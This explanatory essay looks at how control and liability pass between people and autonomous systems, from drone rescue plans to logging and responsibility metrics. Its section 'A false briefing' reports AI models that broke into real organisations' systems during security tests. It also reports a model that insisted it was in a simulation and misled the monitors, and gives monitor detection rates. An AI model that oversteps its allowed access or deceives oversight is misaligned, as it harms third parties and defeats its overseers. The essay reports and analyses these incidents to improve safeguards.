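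In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when only programs trade with each other. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, programs traded at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the other side must have known the trades were a mistake. Because the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the majority examined what the programmer had known and believed, from writing the program up to the time of the trades. They found that the programmer had not known of a mistake and held that the exchange should not have reversed the trades.

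A court could judge the flood drone's planner in much the same way, by what they knew when they set the ten-minute wait. This reasoning fits a language-model agent less well, because nobody wrote a rule that produced a particular purchase. A court might instead consider what the developer knew from tests or what the user knew when granting permission, and it could hold different people responsible depending on which it considered.

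The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable, even without fault, if a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. In judging whether a product is defective, a court may consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.

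This answers part of Matthias's argument, because a victim need not prove that anyone could have predicted what the machine would learn. The victim must still show a defect and a causal link, but a court may presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or property used only for work, so it probably would not cover a mistaken flight booking or an overwritten company codebase.

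If a drone sold after that date injured a swimmer with a raft because its height sensor was faulty, the swimmer would have a fairly simple claim against the manufacturer. The case would be harder if a person drowned because the drone had dropped its only raft beside a calf. If the manufacturer had stated the error rate accurately and the rescue service had accepted it, the service's decision to rely on the drone might matter more than any defect.

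The EU AI Act requires human oversight mainly for uses it classes as high-risk. The provider must design the system so that humans can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act lists systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, so a civilian search drone that ranks possible victims may well qualify. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and most office assistants are not high-risk.

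The 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A rescue service should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates. A breach can lead to a fine, but the Act doesn't entitle victims to compensation. The Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend on national law.

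### What moves liability, and to whom

| Field | Trigger | Party liable | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car with a user in charge, Britain | Switching on an authorised feature removes liability for driving offences, and the end of the transition period restores it | User before and after. In between, the self-driving entity faces regulatory action and the insurer pays victims | Length of the transition period. The scheme is not yet in force |
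| Car with no user in charge, Britain | Start of a driverless journey | Licensed operator for overseeing the journey, self-driving entity for the driving | Detailed duties of operators and remote staff |
| Automated car, Germany | A request to take over starts the duty to do so. An accident makes the keeper liable | Keeper without proof of fault, driver unless not at fault | How quickly a driver must respond in a given case |
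| Driver assistance, Florida | The crash. No legal handover occurs | Driver, and manufacturer for its share of fault | The Benavides appeal, including the punitive damages |
| Autonomous weapons | Order to activate or deploy | Commander with the required knowledge, and the state for violations by its forces | Reckless deployment, and whether new rules will be binding |
| Software agents, United States | Harm caused by the agent, or a contract it forms | Developer or user if at fault, and usually the user under a contract | How to divide fault, and what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions |
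| Software agents, European Union | Sale of a defective product, or high-risk use without proper oversight | Manufacturer for covered damage, provider or organisation using the system for fines | Financial losses, claims based on fault, and the timing of the oversight duties |

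## Writing and signing the limits before the mission begins

After an accident, a court or an inquiry will want to know what the planner and the authoriser knew before the mission began. A signed plan is good evidence of that. Writing it also makes them settle questions that nobody will have time for later, such as what the flood drone does if the relay fails while the drone is hovering over a person.

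### The procedure

The work falls into eight steps:

1. List the decisions the agent may face, including minor ones such as discarding a heat trace.
2. For each decision, enter the rule that moves control and any time-out.
3. Limit the area, the duration, the tools and the actions the agent may take.
4. Choose a fallback action for each likely failure, including silence, a lost link and a situation that the plan doesn't cover.
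5. Name one person to answer for each entry, and one to answer for their combined effect.
6. Rehearse the whole plan with the real equipment and the people who will use it.
7. Have the authoriser sign the final version, including the estimated chance that the agent will act alone.
8. Set the conditions that cancel the approval, and put them on the same page as the signature.

Rehearsal comes before the signature because it often exposes gaps. The best sequence calculated for the drone was to ask the operator, drop a buoy at minute 10 and act alone at minute 15. But the drone carries only one buoy, so if it drops it on the first trace, the plan has no rule for the second. A planner could easily miss this on paper but would notice it as soon as a rehearsal included two traces in a row.

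The entries also depend on one another. A 15-minute time-out will not work if the battery allows only 12 minutes of hovering, so the planner may have to go back to step 2 after finishing step 3.

### Advance control directives

Devitt developed a version of this idea, the advance control directive, for weapons and other military systems. The directive is agreed before a mission and sets out what an agent may do when no human can decide at the time. One of the less controversial examples is a set of rules for robots that rescue miners from tunnels. Devitt argues that any autonomous weapon whose use is justified ought to have a directive, but does not defend any particular weapon.

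The model comes from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Other people later act on the patient's decision, and sometimes the patient dies as a result. A signed directive is valid only if the patient had the mental capacity to decide and had accurate information. It also carries more legal weight if the patient had repeated, detailed conversations with doctors than if they had only one.

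Devitt applies similar tests to commanders. A commander who signs freely, understands the system and is competent to judge it meets the conditions for moral responsibility at that moment, and stays answerable for what the system does later. Devitt compares this to someone who plants a garden and feels responsible for the harvest six months later. By these tests, a commander whose staff withheld facts to get a signature is not morally responsible for the result, and an inquiry should turn to the staff.

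Commanders can gain the necessary understanding only through long preparation, which Devitt calls advance control planning. Some systems act too fast for anyone to follow, others act so slowly that people stop paying attention, and a swarm does too many things at once. Devitt proposes changing the speed in simulation. Commanders would watch a cyber-defence system in slow motion and go through its decisions one by one. They would watch an undersea surveillance vehicle sped up, so that its long, uneventful journey became a series of decisions. Lawyers, engineers and experienced operators would work through scenarios with them. Commanders would also need training in probability and reasoning about complicated hypothetical cases.

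The finished directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out. It would also cover the legal rules, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and what the system must record. Commanders would have to plan for inaction too. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that finds a stranded boat should help if that would reveal its position. The drone's planner must similarly decide what the drone should do about a trace it passes on its way home with a low battery.

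Devitt would require the commander who signs to know the system intimately, while more senior commanders could rely on a summary. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, the senior commander should perhaps accept ultimate responsibility. The person with the most responsibility would then have the least detailed knowledge, which could recreate the split between programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about. The summary would need to include at least the system's main weaknesses and the chance that it will act alone.

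Another weakness of the comparison with medicine is that commanders sign for other people's lives, while patients sign only for their own bodies. Devitt replies that commanders also risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having been involved in serious wrongdoing or harm. That is true, but the person who authorises the drone will not drown if the plan is bad, so they may sign too readily. Making them look at the rehearsal results first is a sensible precaution.

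Devitt offers a method and leaves the legal requirements to each country. No experiment has yet compared commanders who prepared a directive with those who did not. Australia, Devitt's case study, has not committed to the idea.

### When the directive does not cover the situation

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that medical directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some dementia patients, and some elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. A patient's condition can change quickly, and it is extremely hard to discuss every combination of illness, prognosis and treatment in advance. Military plans fail in a similar way. Devitt notes that a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British forces at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

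Devitt's best reply is that people can limit what a machine does, which they cannot do with an illness. The planner has to foresee only what may happen to a drone that stays in one valley for 80 minutes and can release two objects, not everything that may happen in a flood. If even that is too much to foresee, the planner can remove the raft. This reply works well for short missions with few tools, but it is much weaker for a commander whose system must operate for weeks against an enemy trying to surprise it.

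Devitt also says the machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from what the commander authorised. This is reasonable for the flood drone, whose software stays the same throughout the flight, but too strong for agents built on language models, which may interpret an instruction in a way its writer did not intend.

Another reply is to include a rule for unfamiliar situations. In Devitt's scheme, the system compares what it senses with the conditions described in the directive, and the planner could program it to stop when the two differ. But the system has to detect the difference. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95% confidence when an enemy has put up cardboard cut-outs to fool it. Similarly, if the drone classifies a swimmer as floating debris with high confidence, it will not apply its rule for unfamiliar situations.

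*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes safeguards that rely less on the agent's judgement. A military agent would have to check in at set intervals, and after a missed check-in it could take only reversible actions until contact resumed. The commander would also set an "irreversibility budget". Each action would be scored from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent would have to stop for new approval when the total reached the budget. This could catch a series of small steps that are harmless individually but add up to something nobody would have approved.

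The budget is less useful against a single bad decision. In Sahoo's invented surveillance mission, each drone has a budget of 5 and could take four actions with the maximum score without using it up. A drone with one raft needs a rule about the raft itself. Sahoo has demonstrated the framework only on paper, with made-up numbers.

The plan will not list every possibility. The authoriser can still openly accept the unlisted ones by signing a warning that the drone may do harm in ways the plan does not describe. Philosophers dispute how specifically the authoriser must have foreseen such a harm to be morally responsible for it.

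### Forbidden and required states

Some limits are too important to leave to a calculation of costs and benefits. Scerri and colleagues found this with Friday, the office assistant that decided when to ask its user about a meeting. Users often knew better than the designers when they would be available, but they could not be expected to state this as probabilities and rewards. The researchers therefore let users forbid or require particular actions and states (situations).

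| Constraint | Exact meaning | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent reaches this state with probability 0 | Too little charge to fly home |
| Forbidden action | The agent reaches this state and takes this action there with probability 0 | Releasing the raft directly above a person |
| Required state | The agent eventually reaches this state with probability 1 | Back at base |
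| Required action | The agent eventually reaches this state and takes this action there with probability 1 | Sending its list of traces after landing |

A user who was always in the office at meeting time, for instance, could forbid Friday to do anything at that moment except ask.

If the constraints together forbid every action in some state, the agent must avoid that state, so any earlier action that might lead there is also forbidden. Prohibitions can spread in this way back toward the start of the mission.

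Suppose the drone uses 1% of its charge each minute and needs 20% to get home from the far end of the valley. The planner forbids it to fall below 20% there, or to abandon a raft question before minute 15 unless the operator answers. The drone might have to wait the full 15 minutes, so it must not start a question there with less than 35% charge. If the planner also requires it to ask about every trace that looks like a person, it must stop searching before its charge falls below 35%. The planner may not have intended the rule about getting home to limit the search for people in this way.

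The constraints take priority over the calculated optimum. Scerri and colleagues' algorithm removes every option the constraints forbid, then finds the best plan among the rest. If the drone finds a trace at 34% charge, it will not ask the operator, even if asking has the highest expected score.

If the drone carries a buoy, forbidding it ever to make the raft decision alone loses 3 points, compared with the 8.1 calculated earlier. The drone can still ask, drop the buoy at minute 10 and keep waiting, which is worth 75.6 points, compared with 78.6 if it may decide at minute 15. An authoriser might well accept that loss on each question to keep the decision with a human.

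Scerri and colleagues measured the effect of constraints by applying all ten that Friday users had supplied to one meeting. The constraints eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions per remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly its square root, which was still far too many to choose among by hand. No individual user could or would supply ten constraints. Prohibitions are therefore best for a few things that must never happen, with the other decisions left to calculation.

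The exact probabilities must be applied carefully outside an office. Taken strictly, they forbid the drone to take off if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that a headwind will drain its battery. No real drone is certain to return to base, either. A planner can leave rare events out of the model, but the guarantee then applies only to the model, and the authoriser should see a list of what it omits.

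### Fallback actions and lost links

An aircraft that loses contact with its pilot usually follows a fixed set of pre-approved actions. Search (2026) points out in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published in the defence outlet War on the Rocks, that this lets the crew know in advance what the machine will do. The planner needs to choose equally definite fallback actions for the flood drone, and should treat an operator who doesn't respond and a lost connection as separate cases.

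On expected score alone, a drone that has lost its link should decide immediately, because waiting gains nothing when the link is dead, whereas an operator who is only silent may still answer. However, an authoriser who accepts a 5% chance of the drone acting alone is assuming that the link works. Including the earlier 10% chance that the link is dead from the start raises the chance of the drone acting alone to 14.5%. With a dead link, the drone would make every raft decision alone for the rest of the flight.

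Returning to base is a common fallback because it protects the machine and people on the ground. For a drone above someone in the water, it also means leaving that person there, so the planner has to choose between harms. Sahoo's limit to reversible actions has the same drawback, because the drone can fly back but the harm to the person may be permanent.

The rescue service in this example decides that a drone without a link may not drop its raft. The drone instead drops the buoy, records the position and climbs to try to regain contact. If that fails, it goes home and reports the trace. Someone the software had correctly identified may die as a result. Another service could reasonably let the drone drop the raft, but its authoriser should approve that separately, because a 5% chance of the drone acting alone is very different from a certainty.

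### How much freedom to leave inside the limits

Search, a test pilot, was the first person in the US Air Force to operate one of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. During a live test, the agent had to hold an altitude and speed inside a set area. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search took over and put the aircraft on a preplanned heading.

Despite that experience, Search argues that operators should stop assuming that every surprise is a fault. If one corner of a patrol area closed, a human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but an agent might cut across the corner instead of flying along the boundary, and this might cover more ground. Search wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" for supervising such systems on any aircraft. It would rate a task by how hard it is for the agent rather than for a human, and would express the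 risk as a probability. The estimate would include how much attention the operator has available, because a pilot chasing an enemy at full speed may manage only one command every five minutes. The manual would also set out what operators are responsible for as conditions change.

Permission limits for software agents start from the opposite concern. Coding agents such as Claude Code check proposed actions against rules and block any that go too far, even clever ones. The two approaches are compatible if they cover different things. Permissions can set what an agent is allowed to do, and a manual can help a person judge what it does within those limits. An odd search pattern inside the valley needs little supervision because the operator can correct it later, but an odd reason for dropping the raft is much more serious.

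Software developers can enforce some limits with a program that checks each request the agent makes for a file or network address and refuses the forbidden ones. An autopilot can similarly keep a drone inside a boundary on a map. But no such program can ensure that the drone drops its raft only to a person, because someone or something must first identify the person correctly.

Search's proposal is least convincing on how operators should respond when the agent does something unexpected. Judging an unexpected action on its merits takes time and information, and a pilot who can send one command every five minutes has little of either. The manual would still have to specify what the agent does if the operator can't tell whether the action is a clever solution or a mistake. Search draws on test flying and offers no measurements of how well operators can tell the difference.

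### A false briefing

Even a carefully written limit can fail if the description of the mission is wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described such a failure, in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident.

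The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a test machine. In its instructions, Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, and did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. The internet connection was in fact open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, and neither company knew. While searching for the information, the models broke into outside systems.

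The models in the first three incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One eventually recognised this and stopped. Another recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise. The third kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence. The model that had assumed it had permission attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model that insisted it was in a simulation behaved much as before when there were clearer signs that the situation was real, and stopped attacking only when those signs were unmistakable. Anthropic now says that its models showed biased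 reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. An accurate briefing would probably have prevented some of the harm, but these results are a reason not to rely on a briefing alone.

They also show why a planner should distinguish a stated limit from an enforced one. A stated limit, such as "stay inside the valley", works only if the agent understands and follows it. An enforced limit, such as an autopilot that turns the drone back at the boundary, works whatever the agent concludes, if somebody has set it up correctly. The models had neither kind of limit on internet use. The sentence about having no access was false, and it may have made matters worse, because a model that relied on it could infer that anything it reached was part of the test.

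In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the barrier fails. Anthropic also advises testers to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, state which targets and actions are allowed, and confirm that the task is possible, since agents often look for ways around an impossible one. In Anthropic's own tests, a monitor now blocks attempts to leave the test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a human.

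Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic checked how its existing safeguards would have handled the first three incidents. The classifier used in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of one model's actions, 55% of another's and only 7% of the third's. A different monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 50% of the first model's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning. When it could, it flagged only about 1%, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor as well. An independent check should therefore get its facts from a source other than the agent.

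The rescue service could make a similar mistake during an exercise. Suppose the drone's instructions include "The raft bay is locked", but a technician has unlocked it to load a dummy. The software might treat a release command as harmless. "Do not release the raft" would be a better instruction, and a physical lock that someone tests before each flight would be better still. The plan should name the person who tests it. In the Anthropic case, both companies could have checked the connection, but neither checked it well enough to find the fault.

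### The drone's signed sheet

The sheet below puts the whole plan on one page. Its entries, like the rest of the example, are invented. "Enforced" means something other than the drone's recognition software applies the limit.

| Entry | Rule or limit | Stated or enforced | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and search | Drone decides. Operator may redirect the search | Stated | Planner |
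| Heat traces | Drone ranks them. Operator can see all of them | Stated | Planner |
| Raft, minute 0 | Drone asks the operator | Enforced: a separate lock holds the raft until the operator approves or minute 15 arrives | Equipment engineer |
| Raft, minute 10 | If no answer has arrived, drone drops the buoy and keeps waiting | Stated | Planner |
| Raft, minute 15 | If no answer has arrived, drone decides alone. It drops the raft if the chance of a person is above 33%, otherwise it records the place and moves on | Stated | Planner for the threshold, software engineer for the estimate |
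| Forbidden action | Releasing the raft directly above a person | Stated | Software engineer |
| Area | Between the dam and the road bridge | Enforced by the autopilot | Flight engineer |
| Duration and charge | Home within 80 minutes. No raft question below 35% charge | Enforced by the autopilot | Flight engineer |
| Tools | Camera, radio, one buoy, one raft | Enforced: nothing else is aboard | Equipment engineer |
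| Link lost for three minutes | No raft drop. Drop the buoy if still aboard, record the place, climb to regain contact, then go home | Enforced for the raft: the lock stays shut | Planner |
| Situation not covered | Keep the raft, send a picture, await orders, and go home when the charge requires it | Stated | Planner |
| Chance of acting alone | 5% for each question, at most 13% for the flight | Estimate, for a working link | Planner for the figures, authoriser for accepting them and the combined plan |
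| Authority to act alone ends if | The buoy is gone, the drone has asked three raft questions, or the operator takes on a second drone | Enforced: the lock then opens only for the operator | Authoriser |
| Whole approval is void if | Anyone changes the software, relay or operator after the rehearsal | Stated: flight engineer checks before take-off | Authoriser |

*Signed before take-off, with date and time: planner, operator, authoriser.*

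The operator signs to confirm they know the decision passes to the drone at minute 15. Because of the relay delay, their screen should count down to minute 14.

The 5% chance of the drone acting alone is based on an average answer time of five minutes. In the exercise on a quiet flight, 34 of 40 answers arrived by minute 10, which is consistent with the 35 or so that the formula predicts. If the average rose to 6.5 minutes, the chance would double to 10%. On a busy day, when answers take 15 minutes on average, it would be 37%, so the drone loses its authority to act alone when the operator takes on another drone.

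The 13% is the highest figure for a flight with three questions. It assumes that whenever the operator answers in time, they reject the trace, so the raft is still aboard for the next one. The figure is a little lower than three separate 5% chances would give, because the drone is not allowed to act alone on later traces once it has used the buoy.

The enforced entries need testing on the day of the flight. The stated entries depend on the recognition software, and the weakest of them is the ban on dropping the raft directly above a person. If the drone mistakes a swimmer for debris beside the trace it is watching, it may drop the raft on the swimmer without detecting that it has broken the ban. The authoriser should know this before signing. If someone updates the software on the morning of the flight, the rehearsal results no longer apply, and the authoriser must see new results and sign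 again.

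## Recording transfers and tracing responsibility afterwards

The signed sheet sets out what people expected the flood drone to do. If the flight goes wrong, investigators also need an accurate account of what happened, because an incomplete log can make the wrong person look responsible.

Suppose the drone asks about a heat trace, receives no answer, and drops its only raft at minute 15. Nobody is there. The trace was the warm engine of an abandoned car. The operator's "no" reaches the drone at minute 17. If only the drone keeps a log, the operator seems to have answered two minutes late. The log from the operator's station changes the story:

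| Minute | Event | Time left on the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drone sends a picture and a question, with an estimated 58% chance that the trace is a person | Nothing on screen yet |
| 4 | Picture reaches the operator | 10 minutes |
| 10 | Drone drops the buoy | 4 minutes |
| 13 | Operator sends "no" | 1 minute |
| 15 | Control passes to the drone, which drops the raft | None |
| 17 | "No" reaches the drone | None |

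According to the screen, the operator replied with a minute to spare. The countdown allowed one minute for the reply to reach the drone, as it had in the rehearsal, but this reply took four minutes and arrived too late.

### What the log must hold

To reconstruct a transfer of control, an investigator needs at least these entries:

- who held each decision at each moment, and what moved it, such as a reply or a time-out
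- what each party had in front of them, including the picture as it appeared on the operator's screen, which may be blurrier than the one the camera took
- when each message left and when it arrived, by clocks that agree
- which versions of the rules, the software and the signed sheet applied
- who was answerable for each rule and figure on the day, by name

The log should start before take-off. In this case, a technician had tested the relay that morning and found that an answer now took 10 minutes on average instead of five. A log that began at take-off would omit that finding, which is the most important fact in the case.

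The log also needs protection. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, points out that when a car has no human driver, its driving system could hold the only record of a collision. The drone could likewise hold the only record of what happens over an empty valley, and that record could be lost if the drone sinks. The operator's station should therefore keep its own copy, which the drone's software cannot alter.

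### Recorders in automated cars

A car's ordinary crash recorder, called an event data recorder, is little help in tracing a transfer of control. The regulation on these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, is meant to help people understand crashes and design safer vehicles. It does not cover information about the driver, the location, the date or the time.

For automated cars, a United Nations group developed requirements for a second recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). According to a UN framework document quoted by Doherty (2021), its data should help to establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of both the driving system and the driver. *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the events the recorder must time-stamp, including switching automated driving on or off, leaving the conditions the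 system can handle, and fallback responses. The recorder must also store continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around an event such as a collision.

These requirements are now in an annex to the new UN regulation on automated driving systems, although a country can notify the United Nations that it will not apply the regulation. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. If a car crashed 12 seconds after asking its driver to take over, and only the crash counted as a triggering event, the images would begin five seconds after the request. An investigator would know when the car made the request but could not see the road at that moment, which might matter in judging whether the driver was slow to respond.

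According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the experts who wrote the requirements agreed that the data could be used to settle liability but that this was not the main goal. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European car suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise storage costs. Privacy is another reason to limit recording. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists protection of personal data among the expected standards, along with a fixed storage period, access for authorised parties and safeguards against tampering.

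### Logs of software agents

No comparable regulation specifies what a coding agent must log, so the developer or the organisation using it decides. The log can hold every instruction, command and reply, far more than a car's recorder, and still lack what an investigator needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' records, describes a typical case in which an agent has changed some code, the tests pass, and a reviewer is looking at a short list of the changes. The record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

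Jarmak describes a way to record who holds authority. Each piece of work carries an "ownership epoch", a number that changes whenever the work passes to somebody else. Every action carries the number its author last knew, and the system being changed rejects any action with an old one. This is necessary because a program that has lost its authority may not have heard about it and may continue in good faith. On the drone, the operator would hold the raft decision under number 1 and the drone under number 2 from minute 15. The late "no" would arrive marked 1, so the log would show that the operator still believed the decision was theirs. (If the raft were still aboard, the planner would probably want the drone to obey a late "no" anyway.)

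A log should also record a command separately from its effect. Jarmak describes a case where a program sends a command and the command takes effect, but the program fails before recording the result. If the drone logs "release raft" and then loses power, investigators cannot tell from that entry whether the raft fell. The drone should log the command before sending it and the result afterwards, preferably using a separate sensor in the raft bay.

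The agent's own account is weaker evidence. In Jarmak's scheme, a program can report that its work is ready, but the work counts as complete only when independent evidence supports that. This would guard against the failure in Anthropic's security tests, where a model's reasoning misled the monitor. Jarmak also advises keeping the original record unaltered and writing summaries separately, because readers can't recover omitted details from a summary.

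### Counting the changes that would have mattered

Once investigators know what happened, they can work out whose actions made a difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give every cause of an outcome a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on the factor. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

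If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote decides the result. Five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining winning votes became decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a score of 1. The scores do not add up to 1 because each measures how critical a factor was rather than its share of a fixed total.

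For the wasted raft, an answer sent by minute 11 would have arrived in time. The operator's actual answer would also have arrived in time if the relay had worked properly, because the picture would have reached the screen at minute 1 and, after the same nine minutes of thought, the "no" would have arrived at minute 11. A correct reading of the heat trace would also have prevented the drop. Correcting any one of these failures would have been enough, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. When an accident happens in a system with several safeguards, each failure will often score 1, because every safeguard has to fail for the accident to happen.

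The score gives odd results when failures overlap. Suppose the operator had fallen asleep and the relay had also been too slow for any answer to arrive in time. Either failure alone would have been enough to cause the harm, so each scores only 1/2. The slow relay halves the operator's score, although the operator behaved no better. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility often does not shrink when another also caused the harm.

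They mention other limits too. A lone voter in a 1–0 election scores the same as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, though the second group might reasonably feel less responsible. The score also ignores how much each person contributed. In their porch example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish and another dumps 100 on a porch that can bear 999. (The paper scores each of them 1/2, but by its own definition both should score 1, since the porch would have held without either load.) Nor does the score account for intentions or what else a person could have done. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later version that considers what is normal. This version might single out the relay fault, since a time-out at minute 15 was part of the plan.

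Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

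An inquiry can also calculate blame from what a person should have known. If a doctor has never heard of a drug's dangerous side effect, the doctor's degree of blame for a death it causes is 0. If the side effect is well documented and the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, the degree of blame is high. People still have to argue about what the doctor should have known, because the formula doesn't determine that.

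### Estimating the human's share

Douer and Meyer measure how much of a result came from the human and how much from the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's average share over many decisions as

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

*Z* is the action that follows, *Y* is everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once *Y* is known. If an operator always follows the drone's advice, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the operator ignores the advice, the share is 1. If the drone recommends a drop half the time and the operator overrules one recommendation in ten, equally often in each direction, the share is 47%.

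Using this model, Douer and Meyer calculated that the human's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. The calculation assumes that the human is rational, knows the machine's error rates, and agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of error is. When the machine was three times as good, the share was under 10%, but it rose to 40–50% if the human weighed errors very differently from the designers. The model gives the same share for a human in the loop and on the loop because it ignores time. An organisation can therefore give someone the final say and still leave them with very little influence.

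Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, checked the model against people's behaviour. In their first experiment, 60 students in Tel Aviv judged whether factory items were defective from the length of a rectangle, with help from a red or green signal. Half the students had an easier version of the task, and everyone worked with both an accurate and a less accurate signal. In three of the four combinations, the students' average share of responsibility was within 13 percentage points of the best possible share. In the fourth, which paired the harder task with the accurate signal, their share was 46% when it should have been 12%, and they would have done better by just following the signal.

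The share therefore measures influence, whether good or bad. An operator who overruled one recommendation in ten at random would also score 47%.

An inquiry usually has only one event to examine, so the average is of limited use to it. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two further measures for this. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. It compares three sets of probabilities: those based on the machine's information alone (*S*), on the human's alone (*H*), and on both together (*B*). With *D* as the distance between two sets,

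human share of the information = D(B, S) / [D(B, S) + D(B, H)]

In their example, a machine raises an alert, which by itself implies a 72% chance of a real target. What the human sees implies only 1%, and the two together imply 8%. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 for the machine's estimate and 0.16 for the human's, so the human supplied 0.58/0.74, or about 79%, of the information. The human ignores the alert, but the target turns out to be real.

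The other measure scores how reasonable the human's choice was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available choice. Ignoring the alert had an expected value of 7.6 points and acting on it −8.4, so the human's choice to ignore it gets the top score of 1 despite the bad outcome. People who judge by results would miss this. But the scores for worse choices depend on the arbitrary unit used for payoffs, because the formula uses exponentials. Acting on the alert scores almost 0, but it would score 0.85 if all the payoffs were divided by 100, even though the choice would be the same.

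Both measures also require error rates that investigators may not have, and they assume that the human combined the evidence perfectly. When a system chooses and carries out an action alone, as the drone did, Douer and Meyer put the human's contribution at zero.

The operator scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure because a faster answer would have prevented the drop, and 0 on Douer and Meyer's because nothing the operator thought or decided contributed to it. Neither score is enough by itself to blame the operator. Douer and Meyer's measure also leaves out the technician, the planner and the authoriser, because it compares the machine only with its user.

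### Whom observers blame

People who hear about an accident rarely calculate each party's responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person, usually the one nearest to the event, who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Douer and Meyer use the term for people whom designers keep in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when they may be unable to do so.

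*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, on whether people blame a human more when the human's teammate is an AI. Participants read about a two-member bank team that made a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either a person and an AI system or two people, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 assigned all of it to the person being judged. In some versions, that person was the participant.

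| Study | Participants | Person judged | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 across both versions | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
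| 4 | | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

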